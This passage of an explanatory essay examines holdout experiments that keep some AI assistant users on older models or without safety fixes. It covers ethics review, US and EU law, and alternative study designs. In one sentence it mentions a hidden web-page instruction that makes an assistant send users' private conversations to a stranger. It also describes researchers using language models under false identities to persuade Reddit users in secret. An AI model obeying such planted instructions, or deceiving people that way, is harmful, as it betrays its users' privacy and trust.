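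If the April fix is an instruction or a filter, separate from the new model, the company can give it to the held-out million on the same day as everyone else. This also makes the comparison between models cleaner, because the fix can't explain a difference in loneliness if both groups have it. The company gives up only a measurement of the fix itself, which it already had good evidence for. It can't excuse withholding such a fix by saying that it came with the new model.

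The company would still have to check that the fix works on the January model. Anthropic wrote its instruction to write less because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but the instruction made Opus 4.6 perform worse as well. Anthropic has since told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model. If the April fix fails on the January model, or makes it dangerous in some other way, the held-out users need a different fix or a different model.

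The company could also move only the risky conversations to a newer model. Held-out users would keep the January model for recipes and homework, but a conversation about self-harm would go to the model with the fix. The company could then no longer use the holdout to measure how the January model affects people in those conversations, but this is a small loss because it already knows the model is dangerous there. The protection also depends on the company recognising such conversations in time, and some people never mention self-harm directly.

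Old models also cost money to keep running. The company has to set aside computers for a model that few people use and test each fix on an additional model. Anthropic told Nolan that computing power is "a constraint across the entire industry". These costs give companies a reason to keep holdouts short, which is also better for the people in them. But an old model can be cheaper to run than its successor. When it is, the company saves money on everyone it holds back, and outsiders should be suspicious of a holdout that is larger than is statistically necessary.

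A company that lacks the computing power to give everyone its newest model can still add a safety instruction of a few lines to the old one, because that takes very little more.

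## Ethics review and legal duties for company experiments

US and European law mostly does not require companies to give every user a safety fix, although such a requirement would often cost them very little. Companies also usually do not need anyone's permission to run a holdout.

### Why the Common Rule seldom applies

The Common Rule doesn't apply when a company pays for its own holdout to improve its own assistant, because the study has no federal funding and doesn't aim at generalizable knowledge. Yet a holdout closely resembles the studies the rule regulates, since the rule counts changing someone's surroundings for research purposes as an intervention. *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (Calo, 2013) describes how a company can therefore experiment on thousands of consumers to profit at their expense without asking anyone, while an academic who wants to run the same experiment for the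 participants' benefit must first justify it to a board.

Working with a university can make a company's experiment subject to the rule. Elizabeth Buchanan, a research ethicist at the University of Wisconsin-Stout, describes industry sponsoring or joining more and more academic research in *IRB Collaborations With Tech Companies Could Mean What to the IRB?* (2017). If a professor helps design a holdout with federal grant money, or if her university applies the rule to all its research, the university's board has to consider the holdout before it starts. If she only receives anonymous results afterward, the board may decide, as Cornell's did in 2014, that it doesn't need to review the experiment.

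A university board may also be poorly equipped to review company experiments. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which only 6% of boards had adequate tools for considering internet research.

The rule exempts some research from most of its requirements (US Department of Health and Human Services [HHS], 2017). One exemption covers harmless behavioural interventions, but only if they are brief and the participants are adults who agreed in advance. A secret six-month holdout does not qualify, because it is not brief and its participants have not agreed to it.

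State law can reach further than the federal rule. Since 2002, Maryland has required anyone doing research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who funds it. In 2014, the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook and OkCupid broke this law with their experiments on emotions and match scores. An AI company with 100 million users probably has some in Maryland, but because the state law relies on the federal regulations, the company could still reply that it was studying its own product and not seeking generalizable knowledge. That reply would be harder to believe if the company published a paper on whether AI assistants make people lonely.

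### Whether a board could waive consent

If the invented company ran its holdout with a university and the Common Rule therefore applied, the board would have to require informed consent unless the study met five conditions for a waiver. *Waiving Informed Consent*, guidance from the University of California, San Francisco, lists three of them. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, and it must be impracticable without the waiver. If it uses identifiable private information, it must also be impracticable to do with information that doesn't identify people.

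The other two conditions were already in the older version of the rule, which the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* reproduces. The waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and researchers must give participants further relevant information afterwards when appropriate.

Minimal risk means the likely harm is no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. Withholding the March model will usually qualify, since the held-out users keep an assistant that everyone was using in February. It might not qualify if the March model were much better at a task such as recognising medical emergencies.

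A board has to count risks that research prolongs, and once the fix is available in April, the research is the only reason held-out users still face the January model's danger. This holds even though the company could again argue that the danger was part of their ordinary lives because they had been talking to that model every day. In the earlier invented example, six months without a fix led to 180 extra serious harms among a million users, about one per 5,600 people. That is roughly three times an American's chance of dying on the road in the same period.

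The definition also works poorly for an experiment this large, because it considers the risk to each participant rather than the total harm. If the fix prevented only a tenth as much harm, withholding it would add less risk for each user than traffic does. A board that looked only at individual risk might approve the holdout, even though the company would expect 18 more people to be seriously harmed.

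The practicability condition is a problem even for the March model, because the company can write to all its users, and telling everyone about a holdout need not bias the comparison much. The company has a better argument, which is that asking people to opt in would leave it with unrepresentative volunteers. A board might accept this, but it could reasonably ask the company to try statistical weighting first, or to notify users and let them opt out. For the April fix, the company might say that consent is impracticable because hardly anyone would agree. A board should reject this, because the company would be choosing not to ask people on the grounds that they would refuse.

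Identifiable information is a smaller obstacle in both cases. The company needs to know which account had which version, but it can give its analysts codes instead of names. The board would have more reason to object if the analysts wanted to read conversations about loneliness, because people often identify themselves in what they write.

Waiving consent for the March model need not harm users' rights or welfare, unless the company has promised paying subscribers its newest model. Waiving it for the April fix would harm users' welfare, because users who were asked could have protected themselves. The company could meet the condition about later information by sending both groups an explanation in July. But a study has to meet all five conditions, and the April holdout would still fail to meet the others.

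### How companies review their own experiments

When the Common Rule doesn't apply, a company reviews its experiments only if it chooses to. Facebook set up a review process after the emotional contagion controversy. Two of its employees later described the process, in what the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process* presents as the first public account. Jackman and Kanerva, in *Evolving the IRB*, argue that companies should develop their own ethical guidelines because existing ones don't always suit the situations industry researchers face. Tsai (2015), in *Disrupting IRB*, describes a similar effort at Microsoft Research, which built an ethics framework and a submission system for people doing research on the web.

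Polonioli and colleagues propose arrangements that companies could adopt, as does Calo, a law professor. His are committees called "consumer subject review boards", which he offers as a thought experiment.

| Model | Who decides | What triggers review | Whether outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, as Jackman and Kanerva describe it | A research manager, then a group of employees from several fields if the study is sensitive | A proposal for research; the manager judges whether it needs the group | Facebook has published the process but not its decisions, and consulting outsiders is optional |
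| Microsoft Research, as Tsai describes it | Reviewers within the research division | A researcher's submission | Mostly through papers that mention the approval |
| Calo's boards | A small committee of employees with training in fields such as law and engineering | Consumer research at scale, with a fast track for projects clearly meant to benefit consumers | The principles would be public, and the FTC might check companies that wanted legal protection |
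| Polonioli and colleagues' framework | A board of employees and outside members | More than minimal risk | Outsiders sit on the board, and companies could have to publish reviews or release them on request |

Facebook's review process would probably flag a holdout that measured loneliness, because the company promised in its new rules of October 2014 to look more closely at studies of deeply personal matters such as emotions. But perhaps nobody would submit the decision to leave held-out users without the April fix, because the engineers who maintain the holdout see it as a release setting rather than a research proposal. The same gap could arise at Microsoft, since the system Tsai describes is for the research division, while product teams run most of the company's A/B tests.

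Calo's fast track has a similar weakness. It is for projects clearly intended to benefit consumers, whereas his committee would look more closely at a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before demanding a refund. A company could get the April holdout onto the fast track by presenting it as safety research. Calo expects firms to try to game the system, but thinks that having to work through an experiment's ethics systematically would still improve what they do. He also notes that the *Belmont Report*, the 1970s statement of principles behind US research ethics, treats unfairly withholding a benefit as an injustice. A committee that applied this principle would have to consider the people in the holdout as well as the study's purpose.

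Of the four, only Polonioli and colleagues would routinely put outsiders on the board. They worry that a board of employees will have conflicts of interest and that an external one will be too slow. Their compromise would let the employees unanimously approve a test without the outside members if the review takes too long. This would limit delays, but it would also remove the outsiders' influence when they wanted more time. Polonioli and colleagues also say that Facebook's own review board approved the emotional contagion study, which conflicts with the former employee's account that no such board existed.

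The framework proposed by Polonioli and colleagues would require a lot of an AI company. They distinguish visible changes, such as a new button, from "back-end" tests that change the algorithms behind a product. They think informed consent should be a priority for back-end tests because users can't easily notice or examine the changes. Swapping one language model for another is a back-end change. For low-risk tests where asking for consent is impracticable, they would accept either terms of service combined with a right to opt out at any time, or a notice afterwards. They would also have companies screen out vulnerable people. In a holdout from a safety fix, that means giving those people the fix.

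Under one proposal, companies would fill in an "A/B Test Card" with 15 questions about each experiment. One question is whether a longer test would raise new ethical concerns, and another is how the company will monitor the test and stop it if something goes wrong. To answer both honestly at the start of a test in January, a company would have had to plan for the possibility of a fix arriving in April.

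Their version of equipoise needs correcting. They think the medical version would block too many tests, so they call a test unfair when there is clear evidence that one option is better "and most users would be indifferent" about which one they get. Taken literally, this would make the April holdout fair, because users would care about getting the fix. They probably meant that a test is unfair when one option is clearly better, unless most users wouldn't care. On that reading, a company may withhold a slightly better way of formatting lists, but not the April fix.

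AI developers disclose less about how they review experiments than Facebook did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long documents about how they test models for dangerous abilities, but there appears to be no public account of who at these companies decides whether an experiment on users is acceptable. When OpenAI explained the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it described the A/B test as one of its checks on the model but didn't mention any review of the test itself.

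In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week randomised study of ChatGPT use. An IRB approved the study, and the nearly 1,000 participants had agreed to take part. This shows that AI companies can work with IRBs, at least when they recruit volunteers. It doesn't show what happens when a product team changes the model for a million people who haven't volunteered.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

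Review by a formal ethics committee doesn't guarantee that an experiment will be acceptable. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They wanted to know how persuasive AI-written arguments would be to people who didn't know about the experiment. Some of the accounts used false identities, such as those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers used another model to guess a user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts and tailor the argument to that person.

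The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators complained when the researchers told them about the experiment in March 2025. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harmful content, and that they couldn't have tested persuasion realistically if people had known. They later decided not to publish.

An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the project in 2024. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling participants and broke the forum's rules. They could still cite the committee's review. A company's review board would be just as weak if product managers could ignore its conditions.

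The moderators also said that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without returning to the committee. A long holdout can also stop matching what was approved, even if nobody decides to change it. A board that approved the invented holdout in January would have considered an old model and perhaps its successor, but not a fix that didn't yet exist. If the company finds a serious danger in the old version, it therefore needs to send the holdout back for review and give users the fix without waiting for the board to meet.

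### What the law requires

The two legal questions that matter most to a held-out user are whether the company must tell her about the holdout and whether it must give her a safety fix promptly. The table gives short answers for the main laws and bills.

| Law or bill | Date | Does it reach a hosted assistant? | Must users know about a holdout? | Must everyone get a safety fix promptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
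| US consumer-protection law | In force | Yes | If silence would mislead them about something important | Not expressly, but withholding it may be unfair |
| California and New York laws on AI companions | In force since January 2026 and November 2025 | If it counts as a companion | No | Operators need safeguards on suicide and self-harm |
| DETOUR Act | US bill from 2023, now lapsed | Yes, above 100 million users | Only in research designed to alter emotions | No |
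| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | In application since August 2026 | Only for certain high-risk uses, before release | Yes, and they must consent | No, but testers must respond to serious incidents |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Usually if it comes as an app | No | Yes, for security vulnerabilities |
| EU Product Liability Directive | For products released after 9 December 2026 | Yes | No | Not directly, but the company may have to pay for the harm |

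### Consumer protection and the New York case

New York's lawsuit against TikTok depends on what the company told people. According to The Straits Times, the state alleges that TikTok assured users that safety was a top priority and that the platform was suitable for teenagers, while knowingly withholding certain safety tools from some groups. It also accuses TikTok of misleading people about how its reset feature worked. Under this theory, a holdout becomes unlawful when the company doesn't give users what it promised them. TikTok denies the allegations, and no court has decided whether a holdout like this one breaks New York law.

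Other states make similar claims under their own laws. California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and False Advertising Law, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Attorney General James Lead Coalition Suing TikTok* from the state Attorney General's office. New Hampshire also alleges negligence and product liability, as Manchester Ink Link's *NH files lawsuit against TikTok for consumer protection statute violation* reports. A company can't defeat those two claims just by promising less, because a court could find a product negligently designed even if its maker had never called it safe.

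Product liability law can apply to an AI assistant that runs on a company's servers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design. A 14-year-old boy had used the company's chatbot heavily before he died by suicide. The case later settled, so it produced no final ruling on whether such an app is a product.

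If the invented company stated on its website that it fixes safety problems for all users as soon as it can, the statement would be false for the million people without the April fix, and that would matter to anyone deciding whether to use the assistant. The company could remove the statement, but saying nothing can also deceive people if they would reasonably assume that the company had fixed a known danger. It would be much harder to argue that saying nothing about the March model deceived anyone, unless subscribers had paid for the latest version.

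US federal law also prohibits unfair practices, even when they deceive nobody. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. Withholding the April fix plausibly meets this test, unlike withholding better poetry, which injures nobody. The injury from withholding the fix is serious, users can't avoid a danger they don't know about, and the company already has good evidence that the fix works, so it would learn little by waiting.

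Enforcement is the main weakness of these laws. Dickinson (2024), in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, explains that only the FTC can bring a case under the federal law, whereas state laws also let victims sue. Each year the FTC pursues a few dozen cases of online fraud out of hundreds of thousands of reports. Private lawsuits also face obstacles, including terms of service that force each customer into separate arbitration. A more basic problem is that users can't complain about a holdout they don't know about. TikTok's alleged holdout became public through a news report based on a confidential company document.

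Laws in California and New York come closer to requiring the April fix. California forbids companies from operating companion chatbots without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and New York requires AI companions to have a protocol for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts. California defines a companion partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs, which could include a general assistant that people confide in. Neither law mentions holdouts or sets a deadline for improving a protocol. But a company that knowingly left a million people without a working safeguard would struggle to show it was maintaining its protocol for them.

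### The bill that would have required consent

Congress has considered a law specifically for experiments on users. The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023), or DETOUR Act, would have barred large online services from dividing users into groups for certain research without each person's express consent. Accepting general terms of service would not have counted, and neither would consent from anyone under 17. The company would have had to tell participants the general purpose of the research at least every 90 days and let them withdraw.

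The bill applied to behavioural or psychological research with interventions "designed" to "alter or manipulate the emotions of users". This fits most holdouts poorly, though it does fit Facebook's 2012 experiment. The invented company wants to know whether its models affect loneliness and isn't trying to make anyone lonely, so it could argue that the bill didn't apply. That argument would be even easier for a company that withheld a safety fix and measured only how often people came back. The bill also covered only companies with more than 100 million users in a 30-day period, so a company with exactly 100 million would have been exempt.

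An earlier bill text from the U.S. Congress gave review boards a wider role, covering any research on human subjects by a large service. Under the 2023 version, the company would have appointed the "independent" board and would have had to give the FTC the members' names, pay and any conflicts of interest. The FTC would then have had two years to write rules protecting such boards from improper influence. AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct.

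Mark Warner, the senator who introduced it, has since drafted rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks for people. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes the discussion draft Warner released on 29 June 2026. It would give agents that deal with large online platforms legal duties to act in the consumer's interest. A shopping assistant with such a duty could hardly leave some customers exposed to a known fault for research. But the draft concerns online commerce and doesn't set rules for experiments, and Warner has yet to turn it into a bill.

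### European rules on testing and consent

The EU AI Act requires consent for some experiments, but rarely for a holdout. Article 60 of the Act lets companies test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions. The WilmerHale guide *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment as examples of high-risk uses. A general assistant doesn't fall under the article just because many people use it, though a version sold for marking exams or screening job applicants might. The article also covers tests done before a system goes on the market, whereas a holdout normally compares versions the company has already released.

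Where the article applies, participants get much more protection than held-out users do. They must give informed consent beforehand, and the European Union's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024) requires the company to explain the test's aims, conditions and expected duration. Participants may leave at any time without giving a reason. The company may run a test for six months and extend it by up to six more after notifying the authorities. If a serious incident occurs, it must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test. The European Commission's *Recital 141* links these safeguards to the possible consequences of testing for participants, and that reason applies equally to a dangerous assistant already on the market.

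The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July and postponed key duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* reports that the amendments also widened real-world testing from 2 August 2026. The European Union's new *Art. 60a AI Act* lets member states allow similar tests of AI in a further group of regulated products, which includes vehicles and aircraft. These changes do not bring an ordinary holdout under the consent rules. The Act separately requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but not which version they have.

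### Security updates and liability for missing fixes

The Cyber Resilience Act contains the clearest EU duty to send fixes to everyone. From 11 December 2027, makers of products with digital elements must deal with vulnerabilities without delay, provide security updates free of charge, and tell users what they should do. Where technically feasible, they must keep security updates separate from updates that add features. A company therefore can't withhold a security fix from a holdout group merely because it is convenient to ship the fix with a new model.

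This duty would not cover the April fix, because the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. An assistant that encourages self-harm without an attacker's help is dangerous, but that behavior is not a vulnerability under this definition. The duty would probably apply if a hidden instruction on a web page could make the assistant send a user's private conversations to a stranger. Whether it applies also depends on how people reach the assistant. A phone app is a product under the Act, and so are the servers it needs to work if the app's maker is responsible for them. An assistant that people use only through a website probably falls outside the Act.

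The new Product Liability Directive covers more kinds of harm, including death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological damage. It applies to software however the company supplies it, including an assistant that runs on remote servers. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but she doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

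Under its rules on updates, a product isn't defective merely because its maker has released a better product or update. But a company can be liable when its product is unsafe because it lacks an update needed for safety, if providing that update was within the company's control. A held-out user therefore has no claim just because the March model was better, but she may have one if the January model encouraged her to hurt herself while the company withheld the April fix.

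The directive doesn't treat information, such as the content of an e-book, as a product, so a company might argue that an assistant's replies aren't covered either. The injured person could answer that her complaint is about how the assistant works, not about one mistaken sentence. The directive also applies only to products released after 9 December 2026. A user kept on a model from November 2026 might therefore have to rely on the 1985 directive that the new one replaces, and lawyers dispute whether the old directive covers software.

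Causation would also be difficult to prove. In the earlier example, the fix prevented 30% of serious harms, so if a court knew only that an injured user had been in the holdout, there would be a 30% chance that the fix would have protected her. That is too low to show that the missing fix probably caused her injury. Her conversation logs could be much stronger evidence if, for instance, the assistant had encouraged her in the way the fix was meant to stop. Under the directive, courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some technically complex cases. They can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence once someone has presented a plausible claim, which would help a user obtain those logs and the holdout records if she had some reason to suspect that her assistant was missing a fix.

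## Study designs that withhold less or ask first

Before a company secretly keeps any users on an old assistant, it should consider what it could learn from volunteers. Researchers have already run several experiments with volunteers, including two that measured loneliness.

### What volunteers have shown so far

In the AI deactivation experiment, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 regular American users of ChatGPT to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. All of them gave informed consent, and a Stanford review board approved the study. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

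The fourteen-day break from ChatGPT reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day break. People who took the longer break also met others in person more often, but their emotional state, general wellbeing and working hours did not differ significantly. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some wrote that without it they had asked relatives or colleagues for help. Using an assistant may therefore make people lonelier even if they never treat it as a friend.

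There are reasons for caution. Zhao and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the one they found. Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, which may have affected their answers. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could join, and this probably kept out those who depend on it most. OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants, though it had no part in the design or analysis.

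Unequal drop-out is another concern. In the fourteen-day group, 85.9% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group, perhaps because the bonus for complying was $80 rather than $5.71. About one in seven finishers in the fourteen-day group therefore has no counterpart among the one-day finishers. If those extra finishers had become half a standard deviation less lonely than the rest for reasons unrelated to AI, that alone would have produced a gap of 0.07 standard deviations between the groups. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after weighting the results for drop-out, but weighting can only correct for differences researchers measured.

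*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other experiment that measured loneliness, a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any topic the person chose.

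The first reports suggested that these assignments had effects. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT team, associated personal conversations with more loneliness but less emotional dependence. But Fang and colleagues report in their revised abstract that the assigned conditions did not significantly affect loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes, but the study had not assigned them to use it more.

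The revised result doesn't rule out a difference between the conditions. If each of the three modes had about 327 people, a simple comparison of two modes would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, but would probably have missed one as small as the effect of giving up AI.

To find out whether the March model makes people lonelier than the January model, a company needs to compare similar groups of people using each. Neither experiment compared model versions. Zhao and colleagues compared having AI assistants with having none, so their result combines the effects of every model and service participants would have used. Fang and colleagues varied how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about.

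For the Google DeepMind experiment in *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) recruited 992 people to spend 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days talking with an assistant about relationships. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of the person's survey answers, and a third had neither. People's sense of closeness to the assistant changed mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. Without the third group, the researchers might have credited the change to personalisation.

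Five days on set topics is still very different from months of ordinary use. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) add in *Long-term Measurements* that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations, and that such studies include only people willing to join. A company can make its research less artificial by studying people who use its assistant for their own purposes.

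### Giving everyone the update at different times

In a randomised staged rollout, everyone gets the update, but at randomly assigned times. People still waiting serve as the comparison group. A rollout in which nobody misses out permanently is usually called a "stepped wedge" design, according to *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021).

In the invented case, the company could release the March model to 99 million people on 1 March and divide the remaining million at random into four groups of 250,000. The groups would get the model one at a time, on 1 April, 1 May, 1 June and 1 July. At the end of each month, the company would compare the people still waiting with the 99 million. *Model-assisted inference for dynamic causal effects in staggered rollout cluster randomized experiments* (2025) treats such a rollout as a single experiment with a separate group for each starting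 date.

The million held-out users would wait two and a half months on average instead of four. But the company would lose precision as the groups upgraded, and would have the least in the final months, when slow effects are most likely to appear. By June only 250,000 people would still be waiting, and the margin of error would be twice as large as with the full million. If 5% of them answered a questionnaire, the company could still detect an effect of about half a point on the loneliness scale. After 1 July, nobody would be left on the old model.

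A staged rollout can also withhold far more than an ordinary holdout does. Xiong, Athey and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts*, worked out how many people or places should have a change in each period to make the estimate as precise as possible. In their simplest model, with T periods, the best share in period t is

(2t − 1)/(2T).

Over four months, this formula gives one eighth of users the update in the first month, then raises the share to three eighths, five eighths and seven eighths, so on average half of users are waiting. A company that applied it to all 100 million users would withhold the March model for 200 million user-months, compared with 4 million for a 1% holdout. Xiong and colleagues had in mind experiments on cities or clinics, where researchers have few units and need as much precision as possible. A company with 100 million users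 can stagger the dates for a small share of them and release the model to the rest at once.

The analysis can go wrong if an effect grows over time. Suppose the new model makes people one point lonelier in their first month and three points lonelier in their second. One group upgrades in March and another in April. From March to April, loneliness rises by two points in the earlier group and one point in the later group. An analyst who uses the earlier group as the comparison will conclude that upgrading in April reduced loneliness by a point. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) notes that conventional methods can be biased when effects change over time. The company can avoid this error by comparing each group only with people who haven't upgraded yet.

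Friends who have different versions can still affect each other, which makes the measured effect too small. The company could reduce this problem by choosing dates for whole towns instead of individuals. Xiong and colleagues warn that experiments on larger units have much less statistical power, because a thousand towns provide far fewer units to compare than the million people who live in them.

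A staged rollout doesn't involve consent unless the company adds it. The company could tell the million users that they will get the model later than others and let anyone who objects have it immediately.

### Inviting people to upgrade

In an encouragement design, the company makes both versions available to everyone and randomises only an invitation to upgrade, so nobody is denied the version they want. This suits a contested change particularly well, because people who prefer the old assistant can keep it.

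Suppose the company sends a random half of a sample a message recommending the March model. By July, 60% of the people who got the message have upgraded, compared with 20% of the others. Those who got the message average 42.4 on the loneliness scale, and the others average 42. The message caused 40% of people, who otherwise wouldn't have upgraded, to do so, and it raised average loneliness by 0.4 points. The effect of the March model on those people is 0.4 points divided by 40%, or one point.

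Zhao and colleagues report a similar adjustment, since some of their participants also did not follow instructions. Of those who finished the fourteen-day version, 81% avoided AI throughout, compared with 92% of those asked to avoid it for one day.

The calculation assumes that the message affected loneliness only by getting people to upgrade. It would be wrong if the message also reminded them to use the assistant more. To avoid this, the company could send the other half a message about an unrelated feature, so that both groups get a reminder. The result would still apply only to people whom a message can persuade to upgrade. Enthusiasts who upgrade on the first day and people who never upgrade may react quite differently.

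Because the message changed the version for only 40% of people, the company needs 6.25 times as many participants (1/0.4²) to get the same precision as it would if everyone used the version it assigned. To detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, it needs about 39,000 answers from each half of the sample. At a 5% response rate, it has to include about 1.6 million people, which only a large company can do without much trouble.

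Users in this design choose their own version, but that choice isn't consent to an experiment they haven't heard about. The company also has to keep the old model running for everyone and apply every safety fix to both versions.

### Asking people to stay on an assigned version

An opt-in group is the closest substitute for a holdout. The company asks some of its users whether they would stay on whichever version it assigns them for a fixed period. It then randomly assigns half of those who agree to the old version and gives the other half each new one. Researchers took a similar approach to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw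 more untrustworthy content.

The company has to ask for consent before it randomly assigns users to versions. If it instead compared volunteers on the old version with ordinary users on the new one, it couldn't separate the effect of the version from differences between volunteers and everyone else. Even when the company asks first, the result may not apply to people who refused.

Drop-out could distort the result. The company can limit it by offering users in both groups the same reward for staying in touch, even if they change version.

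Because the volunteers are a small group, both averages are now uncertain, so the company needs a larger sample. To detect an effect of d standard deviations, it needs 15.68/d² answers from each half, twice the number it needs from a small holdout compared with a very large group. For an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, that is about 6,270 answers per half. If half the volunteers are still answering at the end, about 25,000 have to join, and about 12,500 of them stay on the old model, compared with a million users in the original holdout.

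| Design | What it measures | What people go without | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up AI | The effect of all the AI assistants people use | AI assistants, for days or weeks | Each participant agrees |
| Randomised staged rollout | The effect of an update until the last group gets it | The update, until their date | None, unless the company asks |
| Encouragement | The effect on people who upgrade because of the invitation | Nothing | Users choose a version but may not know about the experiment |
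| Opt-in group | The effect of a version on volunteers | The update, for half of them | Each participant agrees |
| Ordinary holdout | The effect on users in general | The update, and possibly safety fixes | None |

### Safeguards for a holdout that remains

Some questions may still require a holdout of people who haven't volunteered, for example when too few users agree to join. A company can make such a holdout much less harmful, but most safeguards reduce what it can learn.

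The most important safeguard is to send safety fixes to everyone, although the company can then no longer use the holdout to measure their effects. Akbulut and colleagues accepted a similar loss. In a pilot with 119 people, they saw that the assistant sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions in every version and could not measure the effect of the change by comparing versions.

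The company would still have other evidence about the fix. In the earlier harm calculation, one user in 10,000 came to serious harm each month, or 10,000 of 100 million users. That number would fall to about 7,000 if the fix works as expected, or rise to 13,000 if it backfires by the same amount. Comparing the monthly totals before and after the fix would almost certainly show a change that large, provided the company recorded most of the cases. The same comparison would be a poor way to measure a small effect, because the season or the news may also change the totals.

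Minors and people at known risk should not be in the holdout. Excluding them limits what the study can detect, because they may be the people a model affects most. If the whole effect falls on a tenth of users, as in an earlier example, a study that excludes that tenth will miss it. OpenAI and the MIT team had a related difficulty, since emotional use of ChatGPT was concentrated in a small group and could disappear in an average. A company that wants to know how its assistant affects vulnerable people needs a separate study, with their consent and someone available to help them.

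Some people will become vulnerable during the study. The company should move them to the safest version immediately, but keep counting their results under the version it originally assigned them. If it dropped distressed people only from the old-model group, the old model would look better than it was.

A time limit protects people from a holdout that nobody remembers to end. Meta limits delayed enforcement against harmful posts to seven days, but a week is too short to study loneliness. A four-month limit would miss effects like the one at Pandora, which took a year or more to level off. The company could allow extensions only if early results gave a specific reason to expect a later effect and a reviewer outside the product team agreed.

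Rotating people through the holdout shares the burden more widely. If a different million people take each of four monthly turns, nobody waits longer than a month, but the total number of user-months stays the same and the company learns nothing about the effect of spending four months on the old model. Later groups will also have already used the new model. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X in which the effects of an algorithmic feed persisted after people returned to a chronological one. The loneliness results from the deactivation experiment persisted too. A company that rotates people may therefore measure the effects of the version they used previously along with those of the current one. A better form of rotation keeps the same people throughout each holdout, then exempts them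 from the next few.

### Stopping rules in practice

A stopping rule has to specify an outcome, a threshold, the dates of the checks and who decides. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* points out that an assessment can't identify harm until someone has defined what counts as harm. It also warns that searching many groups for a hidden harm can produce false results. The company should therefore name a few groups in advance, such as people who live alone.

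Each of several repeated checks needs a stricter threshold than a single check would. If the company plans four monthly checks and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm overall, it can allow 1.25% for each check. The two versions then have to differ by about 2.5 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. This is a sensible threshold for announcing that one model makes people lonelier than the other.

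That threshold is too strict for protecting the people held out. A false alarm only makes the company end its study early, while a missed alarm leaves people on a version that is hurting them. The company could instead end the holdout as soon as the old version looks worse by 1.64 standard errors. If it checked four times, it would have roughly a 12% chance of stopping early when the two versions are equally good. Even when the old version really is worse, a study that stops early tends to exaggerate the difference, because chance often helps push the result past the threshold.

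The rule also has to cover harm from the new model. In the invented case, the newer models made people lonelier, so the held-out million were slightly better off. Moving those people to the newer models would protect nobody. The company should keep them on the January model, with its safety fixes, while it repairs or withdraws the newer ones.

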